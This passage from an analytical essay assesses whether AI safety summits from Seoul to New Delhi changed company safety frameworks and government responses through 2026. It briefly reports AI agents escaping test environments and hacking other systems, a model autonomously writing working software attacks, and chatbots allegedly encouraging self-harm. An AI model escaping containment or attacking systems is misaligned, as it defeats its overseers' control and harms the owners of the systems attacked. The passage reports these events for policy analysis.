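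The promise to stop was the strongest part of the Seoul text, and it has weakened the most since. In December 2025 METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and for halting development in eight. By the following summer, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. The institute campaigns on catastrophic risk and gave no company better than a C+, but the companies are unlikely to dispute this finding. Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2026 that they supported having the option to slow down or pause, provided that rivals in other countries, including China, did so at the same time.

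Zhu measured the direction of change more systematically by tracing individual commitments through 12 revisions at seven companies. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. For example, xAI had limited its models' rate of dishonest answers in one test to below 50%. In June 2026, it replaced that limit with general wording about acceptable risk.

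That 75% leaves out 173 new commitments. If they count as strengthening, roughly 250 changes made the frameworks stronger and 230 made them weaker. This count is crude, since a new promise to hold an annual review hardly makes up for the loss of a promise to stop, and a third of the additions came from one revision by Meta. AI models also did much of the coding of the changes, and no second person checked it independently. Still, the frameworks have grown longer and more detailed while their firmest commitments have weakened.

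*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. In the spring of 2025, for example, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the usual safety report, although it had promised in Seoul to "provide public transparency" about its safety evaluations. Its spokesperson did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether the British institute had tested the model. Google published a report later in April. Bengio had welcomed the companies' commitments at the time but told Computer Weekly (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*) that governments would have to back them with regulation, and the later record supports his view.

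### Public-interest AI after Paris

The results of the Paris summit are harder to check because most were projects rather than documents. Nine countries launched a platform for public-interest AI there to support existing public and private initiatives and make them less fragmented, so by the signatories' own description much of the work was already under way. The foundation Current AI also started at the summit, with promises of 400 million dollars from governments, philanthropies and companies. Some of that money might have reached similar projects anyway. The American foundations that made their pledge during the Bletchley Park summit had promised half as much, even though that summit was about a different subject.

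The observatory on AI's energy use has a clearer history. The International Energy Agency opened it in April 2025, two months after governments welcomed the plan in Paris. But the agency had already held a conference on energy and AI in December 2024, and by then grid operators were worried about the electricity demand of data centres. France probably made the subject more prominent among heads of government, but the concern predated the summit.

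### The New Delhi commitments

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments are two promises that companies made, one on usage data and one on multilingual testing. Neither concerns catastrophic risk, though the usage data could help a labour ministry see which jobs are changing.

Some leading companies were already doing both. Anthropic's Economic Index had published anonymised data on the use of its Claude models since February 2025. OpenAI and outside economists released a large study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, that September, and in November OpenAI published a test of how well models handle Indian languages and culture. A later report of the same kind from either company would therefore be poor evidence that the promise had worked.

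The November test may be a partial exception. OpenAI released it three months before a summit in one of its largest markets, so the summit could have been part of the reason. If so, the summit influenced the company before it signed anything, and a researcher who started counting in February 2026 would miss that influence. The Global Network Initiative's claim that it shaped the language commitment through months of earlier work also suggests that some of the influence came before the summit. The best way to test for the summit's effect would be to study a signatory that had published nothing similar before the invitations went out.

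### Standards, training and prizes at AI for Good

AI for Good produces no declaration, so any results would show up in ITU's ordinary work. In July 2018, two months after the second summit, ITU and the World Health Organization set up a group to work out how to evaluate AI for health. It ran until 2023, when the two agencies and the UN's intellectual property agency replaced it with a permanent initiative. Technical standards writers also took up a present harm at the 2024 summit, where ITU began a joint effort with other standards bodies on detecting deepfakes and verifying the origin of images and video.

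ITU would have written AI standards without a summit, however, because governments and companies draft them in its study groups, which meet throughout the year and already existed in 2017. The idea for the AI standards database that ITU and its partners launched at the 2025 summit also came earlier, since a UN advisory body had recommended an exchange for such standards the year before. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists that body's reports among UN measures on AI and describes AI for Good mainly as a forum for innovative applications.

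ITU's training programmes are a similar case. ITU started a coalition on AI skills in January 2025, six months before that year's summit. Attending a summit may have helped partners find each other, as Lampel and Meyer would expect of an event with a weak mandate. The awards for the best use of AI in fields such as farming or medicine show developers what the organisers admire, but give them no particular reason to look for risks.

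### Risk returns in 2026

The New Delhi declaration left out catastrophic risk in February 2026. If summits largely decided which risks governments attend to, catastrophic risk should have stayed low on their agendas for at least the rest of the year.

It returned after four months. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in software, including nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance. Some runs cost less than 50 dollars. When Anthropic released a version with safeguards in June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop it within days. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June and restored them on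 1 July. OpenAI then limited the release of its next model at the government's request.

The United States had endorsed the New Delhi text, which praised "industry-led voluntary measures", but the order to Anthropic was mandatory. The government also did not need the summits to give it the means to act, because export controls on AI technology predate them.

European regulators reacted to incidents as well. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. The Commission's powers to investigate them come from the EU's AI Act, which legislators negotiated separately from the summits.

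In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for agreement within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already set out a UN-centred framework a year earlier, in a report for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, and the UN had been building its own panel and dialogue since 2024. The main change since then was in what AI models could do. The Paris Call, which France organised the same month as Guterres's call, also came after these events.

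Other harms regained attention for reasons that had even less to do with summits. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots from OpenAI, Google and others encouraged users to harm themselves. It also describes the use of AI to select targets in the American military campaign against Iran, where strikes killed many civilians. The government summits had excluded military AI from their statements, so they had produced no agreed language on it when the subject became urgent.

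This is strong evidence that a summit cannot keep a risk off governments' agendas by leaving it out, but weaker evidence that summits make no difference. The signatories at Bletchley Park had named cybersecurity as a special concern two and a half years before Mythos, and by 2026 several governments had people who could test such a model. A government without testers would have had to rely on the company's own description of the model. It is not clear how far the Commerce Department used CAISI's work in June, but whatever they were called, the British and American institutes would clearly have been useful that month.

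The Mythos case may not generalise to other AI risks, because a model that can break into almost any computer gets a government's attention without a summit, whereas a faulty hiring tool seldom forces a minister to act on a particular day. A place on a summit's programme may therefore matter more for less visible harms than for catastrophic ones. Since 2023, the less visible harms have mostly been the ones that hosts sent to other forums or left out of summit texts.
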